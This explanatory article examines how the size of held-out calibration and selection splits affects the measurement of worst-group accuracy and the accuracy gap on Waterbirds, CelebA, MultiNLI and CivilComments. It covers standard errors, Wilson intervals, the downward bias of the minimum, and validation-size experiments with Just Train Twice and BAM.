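# How the size of the held-out calibration split affects worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap

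## What are worst-group accuracy, the accuracy gap and the calibration split?

Group-robust training aims to make classifiers accurate on every group in their data, including groups with very few examples. Ordinary training often fails at this. The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a classifier can label most of them correctly from the background alone. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network on this data. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on waterbirds over land was 72.6%.

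Their network came from empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train a classifier. ERM looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts the label $y_i$ from the input $x_i$. Every example has equal weight. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 4,555 have a background that matches the bird, so relying on backgrounds adds little to the loss.

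### Groups, accuracies and the gap

A group is the set of examples that share a class label and an attribute. The Waterbirds dataset has two labels (waterbird and landbird) and two backgrounds (water and land), which make four groups. In the training data, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. This correlation is spurious because the background doesn't determine what kind of bird is in the image. The groups that break the correlation, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are rare in training and are called minority groups.

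Write $\text{acc}_g$ for the fraction of test examples in group $g$ that the model classifies correctly. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\text{acc}_g,$$

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{average accuracy} - \text{worst-group accuracy},$$

where the weights $\pi_g$ add up to one and the gap is in percentage points. For the network above the gap is 24.7 points.

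The worst group is not always the smallest. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the smallest group has 1,521 training examples, and Liu and colleagues' ERM model classifies 80.4% of that group's test examples correctly. The same model has its lowest accuracy, 67.9%, on a group with 1,992 training examples. A group's rarity is a good predictor of low accuracy, but some groups are also harder to classify.

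A model can shrink its accuracy gap by getting worse at the easy groups, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) includes an example of a misleading gap in its Waterbirds results. Correct-n-Contrast, an earlier training method, has a smaller gap than the paper's own method (2.4 points against 2.9), but its accuracy is lower both on the worst group (88.5% against 92.2%) and on average (90.9% against 95.1%).

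### Which average?

The definition doesn't specify the weights $\pi_g$, and the choice matters a lot on Waterbirds because the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy within each test group and weight it by the group's share of the *training* set, which estimates the model's accuracy on new data with the same mix as the training data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) use the same weighting.

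The per-group results in *Just Train Twice* show how much the choice of weights affects the gap. The ERM network scores 99.3% on landbirds over land, 96.3% on waterbirds over water, 73.3% on landbirds over water and 72.6% on waterbirds over land. These groups make up 73.0%, 22.0%, 3.8% and 1.2% of the training set, and weighting by those shares gives the published average of 97.3%. Weighting by the test set's proportions instead gives an average of 85.9%, which reduces the gap from 24.7 points to 13.3 with no change to the model. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods, includes "adjusted accuracy" among its metrics. This is the accuracy on data in which all groups have the same size, and for this network it would be 85.4%, with a gap of 12.8 points.

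A Waterbirds gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average was used to compute it. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the test set has nearly the same group mix as the training set, so the two weightings give ERM averages less than a tenth of a point apart.

With training weights, the average also barely depends on accuracy in the minority groups. Raising accuracy on waterbirds over land by twenty points would raise the Waterbirds average by about a quarter of a point. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had the same 97.3% average as Liu and colleagues' network, but only 60.0% accuracy on its worst group.

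### Two alternatives to ordinary training

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, replaces the average in the ERM objective with a maximum over groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss as training proceeds, and scales each update to the network by the weight of the example's group. It needs a group annotation, a label that says which group an example belongs to, for every training example.

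The Group DRO objective does little by itself. On CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy under standard settings, because a network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss in any group. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which prevents the perfect fit, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

A typical classifier consists of a large feature extractor, which turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into a decision. Last-layer retraining freezes the feature extractor and fits the final layer again on other data. Kirichenko and colleagues use data in which all groups have equal size and call this method deep feature reweighting. Only the small set of examples used for retraining needs group annotations.

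### Held-out data and its three uses

Machine learning researchers normally divide labelled data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing among models and settings, and a test set reserved for the final measurement. Held-out data here means labelled examples not used to train the network's features.

Group failures may not show up in training accuracy, so some examples have to be held out of training to detect them. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network classified every training image correctly, but only 60.0% of the test images in its worst group. It had fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognize new ones reliably.

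*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to use held-out examples that have group annotations.

The most common use of the calibration split is to choose a model. The researcher trains many candidates, computes each one's worst-group accuracy on the split, and keeps the best. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one network, gives extra weight to the examples that network got wrong, and trains a second network on the reweighted data. It uses group annotations only to choose the settings.

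Another use is to refit part of the model, as in last-layer retraining, so that the held-out examples directly determine some of its parameters. Qiao and colleagues object to both uses. They think model selection makes too little use of expensive annotations, while refitting confines the most important part of training to a small dataset and ignores the larger pool of examples without annotations.

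Their own proposal is to use the annotated examples to compute weights for other examples. Formally, they look for non-negative weights $w_i$, adding up to one, that solve

$$\min_w \; \max_g \; L_g\big(\hat\theta(w)\big), \qquad \hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ of the annotated data. The method first sets aside a random part of the training set, for instance a tenth, and trains the features on the remainder. It then refits the last layer on the weighted tenth, estimates how a small change in each example's weight would affect each group's loss on the annotated data, adjusts the weights and repeats. No parameter is ever fitted to the annotated examples themselves, but they steer the whole second stage.

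Methods that refit or reweight still need data for choosing their settings, so they usually divide the validation set in two. The calibration split is used to refit or adjust the model or to supply the weights, while the selection split is used only to compare candidates. Ye and colleagues use half of the validation set for each, as do LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. Kirichenko and colleagues also start with halves, but after choosing the strength of their penalty they refit the last layer on the full validation set. Two papers can therefore start from the same validation set and have calibration splits that differ in size by a factor of two.

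Qiao and colleagues argue that the two halves must be kept apart even in their method, where the annotated examples never train the classifier directly. The weights can still overfit to those examples, and a validation score on the same examples would then overstate the model's performance. They demonstrate the problem on CelebA.

In machine learning, "calibration" more commonly refers to how accurate a classifier's stated probabilities are. In a calibrated classifier, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Yang and colleagues measure this separately, as expected calibration error. A calibration split is instead used to adjust the classifier's decisions, and better worst-group accuracy doesn't imply more accurate probabilities.

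### The four standard datasets

Most of the evidence about held-out data comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute because the training set has about sixteen blond women for every blond man. In MultiNLI the model must decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions, so each group pairs one of the three answers with the presence or absence of negation.

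The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic online comments. The attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. The attribute is less correlated with the label than in the other datasets (58% of toxic training comments mention an identity, against 38% of the rest), and much of the imbalance is due to only 11% of comments being toxic.

The group counts below come from LaBonte and colleagues, with one correction. They list 2,225 images for each group of landbirds in the Waterbirds test set, but each count must be 2,255 for the groups to add up to the 5,794 images that Yang and colleagues report.

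| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond, female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | non-blond, male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
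| | blond, male | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 2,944 | 8,769 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
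| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |

Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments depends on which of two groupings a paper uses. The table uses four groups. Other papers treat eight identities separately, which gives sixteen overlapping groups and usually a lower worst-group accuracy. Deep feature reweighting gets 70.1% on the worst of sixteen groups in Kirichenko and colleagues' evaluation and 81.8% on the worst of four in LaBonte and colleagues', though the implementations also differ somewhat. Ye and colleagues compare that 81.8% with 57.4% for ERM, which matches Liu and colleagues' sixteen-group figure, so some of the apparent improvement probably comes from the difference in grouping.

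The Waterbirds validation set has a different mix of groups from the training set, which matters for every result that uses it as held-out data. Sagawa and colleagues took a random fifth of the original training photographs for validation and gave each class equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. They wanted enough examples to measure the rare groups, and could choose the backgrounds because they were making the images themselves. The classes are still unequal, with 933 landbirds and 266 waterbirds. But the validation set holds 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in a training set four times its size. With the training set's mix, it would hold about 14.

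Sagawa and colleagues warn that a typical application would not have such a validation set, and that tuning on a skewed one would probably be harder and noisier. For methods that refit the model, LaBonte and colleagues point out that just training on the Waterbirds validation set can improve worst-group accuracy, even without explicitly balancing the groups, because that set lacks the spurious correlation.

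CelebA is closer to the ordinary case because blond men make up 0.9% of both its training set and its validation set. MultiNLI's validation set also has the same mix of groups as its training set, since Sagawa and colleagues shuffled the available data and divided it at random. They made the validation and test sets larger than in the original release, again to get more examples of the rare groups.

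A validation set's total size is therefore a poor guide to its smallest-group count, the number of examples from its rarest group. CelebA's validation set is almost seventeen times as large as that of Waterbirds, but its smallest-group count is 182, compared with 133 for Waterbirds. Cutting each set in half leaves about 91 blond men in each half of CelebA's and 66 or 67 waterbirds on land in each half of Waterbirds'.

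## How precisely can a small split measure the worst group?

A split's smallest-group count limits how precisely it can measure worst-group accuracy. Suppose a model would classify a fraction $p$ of a group correctly if it saw every possible example, and the split holds $n$ random examples of that group. The measured accuracy varies from one random draw to the next, with a standard deviation of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

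This is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for tests of language models and suggests reporting the standard error with every score. When $n$ is large, about 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy.

If a model's true accuracy on waterbirds on land is 90%, measuring it on the 133 in the full Waterbirds validation set gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Half the set gives 3.7 points. A tenth of the set has about 13 of these birds and gives 8.3 points, so a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of 75%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many examples. At 90% accuracy, reducing it to one point requires 900 examples from a group, and of the four standard validation sets, only CivilComments has that many in its smallest group.

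Examples from other groups make the estimate of average accuracy more precise, but not the estimate of worst-group accuracy, which is usually the noisier of the two. For the ERM network from *Just Train Twice*, a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set would give a standard error of about 1.5 points for average accuracy and 12.4 points for worst-group accuracy. Nearly all the noise in the accuracy gap therefore comes from the worst-group estimate.

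### Small random samples can miss a group

CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images, of which 182 show blond men. A random 1% of it is 199 images, with 1.8 blond men on average. The chance of drawing none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{182}{19{,}867}\right)^{199} \approx 0.16$$

When the sample contains no blond men, the split gives no estimate for that group, and software that takes the minimum over the groups present will report the accuracy of an easier group. In roughly three draws out of ten, the sample contains exactly one blond man, so the group's measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%. It takes about 500 images to bring the chance of a missing group below 1%, and a sample of that size would still include only four or five blond men on average.

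Waterbirds is safer because its validation set has many minority examples. A random tenth will almost certainly include some waterbirds on land, usually between 7 and 20. If the validation set had the training set's mix of groups, a random tenth would contain no waterbirds on land in nearly one in four draws. Sampling a fixed number from each group avoids missing any group, but it requires annotating the groups before choosing the sample.

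### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured accuracy $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with $\hat p$ replacing the unknown true accuracy $p$ in the standard error formula. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. With 13 examples, the method fails badly. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets all 13 right in about a quarter of samples, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If the model gets 12 right, the interval runs from 77.8% to 106.8%.

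Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known accuracies, using samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also contained it less often than intended. Miller recommends the normal interval for tests with a large number of questions, so the practical disagreement is about how many questions are enough. Bowyer and colleagues put the number at a few hundred or more, but don't give an exact threshold. By that standard, the smallest groups in the Waterbirds and CelebA validation sets are too small, or at best borderline.

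They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured value, where the standard error is the one that $p$ itself implies. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Correct | Measured accuracy | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
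|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 of 13 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 77.2% to 100% |
| 12 of 13 | 92.3% | 77.8% to 106.8% | 66.7% to 98.6% |
| 120 of 133 | 90.2% | 85.2% to 95.3% | 84.0% to 94.2% |

For 13 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the normal interval contains the true accuracy in 74% of samples and the Wilson interval in 97%. For 12 correct answers out of 13, the Bayesian interval, which assumes at the start that all accuracies are equally likely, is 66.1% to 98.2%, almost the same as Wilson's. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval is wider, at 64.0% to 99.8%, but guarantees at least 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative for ordinary use.

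A better interval doesn't add information. A score of 12 out of 13 is still compatible with a model that gets a third of the group wrong.

### Why measured worst-group accuracy is too low on average

So far the calculations have been about one group chosen in advance. Worst-group accuracy is the minimum over several measured accuracies, and this introduces a bias as well as noise. Write $\hat a_g$ for the measured accuracy of group $g$ and $a_g$ for its true accuracy. The minimum can't exceed any of the measured values, so for every group $h$

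$$\min_g \hat a_g \le \hat a_h \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat a_g\big] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat a_h] = a_h$$

The lowest measured accuracy is never higher than the measured accuracy of the truly worst group, so its expected value is at most the true worst-group accuracy. It is strictly lower whenever chance can change which group measures lowest. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022), which studies ratios between the lowest and highest rates across groups in the labor market, derives the same result from Jensen's inequality.

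The bias can be large. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of four groups and the split has 13 examples of each. Each group's measured accuracy then has a standard error of 8.3 points. The lowest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, so the measured worst-group accuracy is on average about 1.03 × 8.3 = 8.6 points too low. (An exact calculation with binomial counts gives 8.8.) The average accuracy has no such bias, so a model with no accuracy gap would appear to have a gap of almost nine points. With 133 examples per group, the bias is 2.7 points.

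The bias depends on how close the groups' accuracies are. If one group is at 60% and the other three are at 95%, the 60% group nearly always measures lowest, and the measured worst-group accuracy is on average only a fraction of a point too low, even with 13 examples per group. Small splits therefore underestimate worst-group accuracy more for a model that performs similarly on all groups than for a model that does much worse on one, and on average they understate the improvement from robust training.

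Comparing many models on the same split and reporting the best score creates a bias in the opposite direction, but the two biases don't reliably cancel.

### Correcting the measurement

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six metrics that researchers use to summarize differences between groups, including the difference between the best and worst groups and the largest deviation from the average. They simulated 5,000 people and divided them evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. All six metrics overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the number of groups increased and each group became smaller.

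They have a correction for one of the six, the variance of accuracy across groups. If $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of group $g$'s accuracy and there are $K$ groups, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \sigma_g^2$$

so one can estimate the last term and subtract it. In the example with four equally accurate groups of 13, the true variance is zero, and the expected measured variance corresponds to a spread of 8.3 points, all of it noise.

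A bootstrap interval for the corrected variance needs a second noise correction, because the bootstrap resamples data that already contain sampling noise, which gives each resample roughly twice the noise of the original. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally accurate groups of 50 people. Nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in none of 1,000 trials, whether they used no correction or one. Correcting twice raised coverage to 99.7%. When the groups differed in accuracy, coverage was 15.4% without correction, 67.6% with one correction and 94.9% with both.

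The correction changed their conclusion on real data too. They trained an income classifier on census records and compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, across races and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities, but the corrected intervals included zero. The classifier may still have treated the groups unequally, since the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data and a large difference could have gone undetected.

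Their formula applies to the variance, however, and not to a minimum such as worst-group accuracy. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* suggests cross-fitting, which finds the lowest group on one part of the data, measures that group on another part, and averages over several such divisions. Chance errors that make a group look worst in the first part then don't affect its score in the second. But the first part may pick the wrong group, whose true accuracy is at least as high as the minimum, so the remaining bias is upward. Cross-fitting also divides the rare examples further, which is a serious drawback when there are only 13.

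Lum later worked on a different approach with Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that point estimates for tiny groups are meaningless and that a metric should include the uncertainty. Their "pessimist's" metric takes a lower confidence bound for each group,

$$\hat a_g - 1.64\sqrt{\frac{\hat a_g(1-\hat a_g)}{n_g}}$$

and reports the lowest of these bounds. The "optimist's" metric does the same with upper bounds. Four groups measured at 90% would score 76.4% on the pessimist's metric with 13 examples each and 85.7% with 133. Collecting more data therefore tends to improve the pessimist's score, whereas under the optimist's metric a developer can benefit from keeping a badly served group small.

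The weakness of Himmelreich and colleagues' metric is its normal approximation, which fails as described above. A group with 13 correct answers out of 13, or one out of one, gets a lower bound of 100% and drops out of the comparison, although the metric should allow for the uncertainty in groups this small. A Wilson bound with the same multiplier would give 82.9% for 13 out of 13, which seems like a better way to apply their idea.

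Another option is to borrow information from related groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does this for groups defined by combinations of attributes. In its diabetes data, almost half the groups have fewer than 25 examples. The approach would probably help little on Waterbirds or CelebA, which have only four groups and where the rare one matters because it behaves differently from the rest.

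### What happens as the number of groups grows

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image datasets with a variable number of groups. They redrew photographs of subjects such as birds, dogs or textures in visual styles such as clouds or impressionist painting. Each combination of subject and style is a group, so $K$ subjects and $K$ styles give $K^2$ groups. In the training data each subject appears mostly in one style, and the validation and test sets are balanced.

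They point out that the expected measured worst-group accuracy falls as groups are added, even if all groups have the same true accuracy. Their formula puts the shortfall at $\sqrt{2\ln K^2}$ standard deviations for $K^2$ groups. This is an approximation for very large numbers of groups, and it overstates the shortfall here. It gives 1.67 for four groups and 2.88 for 64, while the correct values are 1.03 and about 2.34. Still, going from 4 to 64 groups more than doubles the bias for a given group size. With 133 examples per group, it would rise from 2.7 points to about 6.

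Having more groups also raises the chance that one of them is truly hard, and low accuracy on that group is a real failure, not a measurement error. Mussard and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy approach zero on some of their smaller datasets while average accuracy stayed fairly high. A score stuck near zero barely distinguishes better settings from worse ones, so it gives an automated search almost no guidance.

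Their alternative is top-M worst-group accuracy, the average over the $M$ groups with the lowest accuracy. They tested $M = 3$ with a method that discards training examples until all groups are the same size. They chose the settings by three different validation scores, and judged each resulting model by its ordinary worst-group accuracy on the test set. These are the test results with 64 groups:

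| Dataset | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial scenes | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing by the three worst groups beat choosing by the single worst group on five of the six datasets, and by 4.0 points on average across all six. Choosing by average accuracy also beat choosing by the single worst group on four datasets. But only the differences for birds and plants are large compared with the published standard errors. Those errors may be too small, because they were calculated as if the 50 runs were independent, when the runs come from only ten selections of subjects and styles. With 16 groups, choosing by the three worst did better than choosing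 by the single worst on three datasets and worse on the other three.

Averaging the three lowest group accuracies reduces the bias as well as the noise. For four equally accurate groups of 13 examples, this top-3 score is about 2.9 points too low, compared with 8.6 for the minimum. But with only four groups, the top-3 score is close to average accuracy and can hide poor accuracy on one group. For example, a model with one group at 60% and three at 95% has a top-3 score of 83.3%. The evidence supports using the top-3 score to choose settings when there are dozens of groups, but not replacing the minimum with it on Waterbirds or CelebA.

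In the related problem of fairness testing, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove that the number of random examples needed to detect a large gap in any single group grows at least in proportion to the number of groups (*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*). If the test instead averages over a small worst-performing fraction of groups, that number grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. Going from 4 to 64 groups would then multiply the data needed by about 4 instead of 16. They also show that if an auditor can choose which groups to sample, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of groups.

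### Test sets have the same limits

Small groups also make test accuracy imprecise, though researchers usually treat it as definitive. CelebA's test set has 19,962 images but only 180 of blond men, so each image changes that group's accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. If a model classifies 162 of the 180 correctly, its accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% Wilson interval from 84.7% to 93.6%. The Waterbirds test set gives a more precise estimate because it has 642 images of waterbirds on land, which reduces the standard error to 1.2 points at the same accuracy.

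Many published differences on CelebA are smaller than this noise. The comparison table in LaBonte and colleagues gives worst-group accuracies of 90.6% for Group DRO, 89.4% for deep feature reweighting and 88.8% for Correct-n-Contrast. These span 1.8 points, or about three photographs. The table also gives each score's standard deviation over three training runs, which ranges from 0.9 to 1.6 points. This measures how much the result varies with retraining, but not how much it would vary with a different 180 men in the test set.

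Averaging over runs removes part of the sampling noise. Miller divides the variance of a score into variation in difficulty between questions and inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the second part, and averaging over retrained networks has a similar effect. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging three answers per question would cut the standard error by about a quarter. If the networks all fail on the same photographs, averaging over them does not reduce the sampling noise.

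### Comparing two models on the same examples

Two models tested on the same examples can be compared more precisely than two separate scores suggest. If the scores come from different random samples, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, or about 3.2 points for two models near 90% on 180 examples. If the models face the same examples, it becomes

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

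where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. Some photographs are hard for both models, so $\rho$ is usually positive. A correlation of 0.5 brings the standard error down to 2.2 points. Miller calls this a "free" reduction, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise recommends paired comparisons in general.

When answers are either right or wrong, only the examples on which two models disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose one network classifies 163 of the 180 blond men correctly and another classifies 160 correctly. They disagree on seven photographs, with the first right on five and the second right on two. The difference is 1.7 points, with a paired standard error of 1.5 points. That is less than half the unpaired standard error, but the difference could still easily be due to chance.

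CelebA also limits how small a difference between two models can be detected. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and an exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach the conventional 5% significance level. Six photographs are 3.3 points of accuracy on blond men, so this test can't distinguish two networks that differ by less than that, however similar their other predictions are. An unpaired test needs a difference of about 6 points.

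*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) warns that checking whether two separate intervals overlap is not a substitute for the exact test. If one network gets ten blond men right that another gets wrong, and the reverse never happens, the exact test gives a probability of 0.2% for a result this lopsided, yet the two intervals overlap.

Pairing works less well for the minimum itself, because two models may have different worst groups and would then be compared on different examples. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* handles this by finding each method's worst group for each data split and random seed, subtracting the two results, and averaging the differences over 50 seeds and 100 splits. It still describes its intervals as approximate. Readers usually can't make paired comparisons from published results, because they need each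 model's prediction on every example or its score on every split, and a table of worst-group accuracies includes neither.

Pairing can't be used for the accuracy gap between two groups, because the groups contain different examples. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) considers WinoBias, a dataset of 3,160 examples that tests whether a system for resolving pronouns relies on gender stereotypes. It calculates that a researcher could claim bias with 95% confidence only if the measured gap was at least 9.75 points. This calculation uses a deliberately cautious bound. The normal approximation, which is reasonable for two groups of 1,580, would require a gap of at most 3.5 points, so 9.75 is probably much stricter than necessary. But a group of 180 has about a ninth as many examples, so its accuracy has about three times the standard error.

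## How large must the split be to choose a good model?

A held-out split can be quite small if it is used only to choose among finished models. In published tests on Waterbirds and CelebA, selection splits with 13 to 18 examples of the smallest group led to models nearly as good as those chosen with ten times as many. Results were mixed with seven to nine examples and erratic with two. Theory doesn't guarantee this success, since the usual statistical bound requires thousands of examples from the smallest group. A small split is enough mainly when bad candidates are rare or far worse than the good ones.

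### How Just Train Twice works

Most of the evidence comes from Just Train Twice (JTT) and its descendants. JTT has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for $T$ epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
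4. Train the final network on the new set, again by ERM.

The last two steps amount to minimizing

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Training of the first network has to stop early, because a network that fits every training example leaves $E$ empty. A network stopped early tends to have learned the spurious correlation and little else, so its mistakes are concentrated in the minority groups. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of $E$ but 1.2% of the training set, which implies an error set of about 257 images. With their chosen $\lambda$ of 100, copies of those images make up about 85% of the final network's training examples in each epoch.

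The researcher uses group annotations only to choose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate, the strength of the penalty on large parameters, and the epoch at which to stop training the final network. These choices matter a lot. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high only between about 40 and 60.

Setting $\lambda = 1$ turns JTT into ERM, so they expect JTT to do at least as well as ERM "given a sufficiently large validation set". With a small one, the hyperparameter search could choose a model that does worse than ERM.

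### Tuning for average or worst-group accuracy

Before asking how many annotated examples are enough, it helps to know what happens with none. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT and two other methods twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy. CVaR DRO minimizes the loss on the fraction of training examples that currently have the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased network finds hard. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

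| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuning JTT for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowers its worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Although JTT is a robust method, it then does worse than plain ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

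Average accuracy favors settings with a weaker penalty and longer training, which let the network memorize its minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues saw the same failure in Group DRO. JTT is robust only in part of its search space, and selecting by average accuracy leads to settings outside that part.

### Shrinking the validation set

Liu and colleagues then retuned JTT with a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the validation set. In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023) ran a similar test on Waterbirds with their own method, BAM.

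BAM has the same two stages as JTT but makes the first network more biased on purpose. It gives each training example $i$ an adjustable vector $b_i$, and adds a multiple of it to the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ during the first stage:

$$\min_{\theta,\,b} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + c\,b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

The vector can fit the label of a hard example, so training no longer pushes the network to learn that example. This affects easy examples less because the network fits them quickly. After this stage, BAM discards the vectors, collects the examples the network misclassifies, and continues training the same network with extra weight on them.

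The table below converts each validation size into the number of examples that a random draw would contain, on average, from the smallest group.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds, smallest group | JTT on Waterbirds | BAM on Waterbirds | CelebA, smallest group | JTT on CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 133 | 86.7% | 89.8% | 182 | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 27 | 84.0% | 89.1% | 36 | 81.1% |
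| 1/10 | 13 | 86.9% | 88.4% | 18 | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 7 | 76.0% | 86.2% | 9 | 82.2% |

The JTT paper is inconsistent about which dataset has the one large drop in performance. The caption of its table places the drop on CelebA, at one twentieth of the validation set, but the drop in the table is on Waterbirds. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because according to the main text, JTT still performs well with as few as 119 validation examples on Waterbirds (a tenth of the set) and 993 on CelebA (a twentieth).

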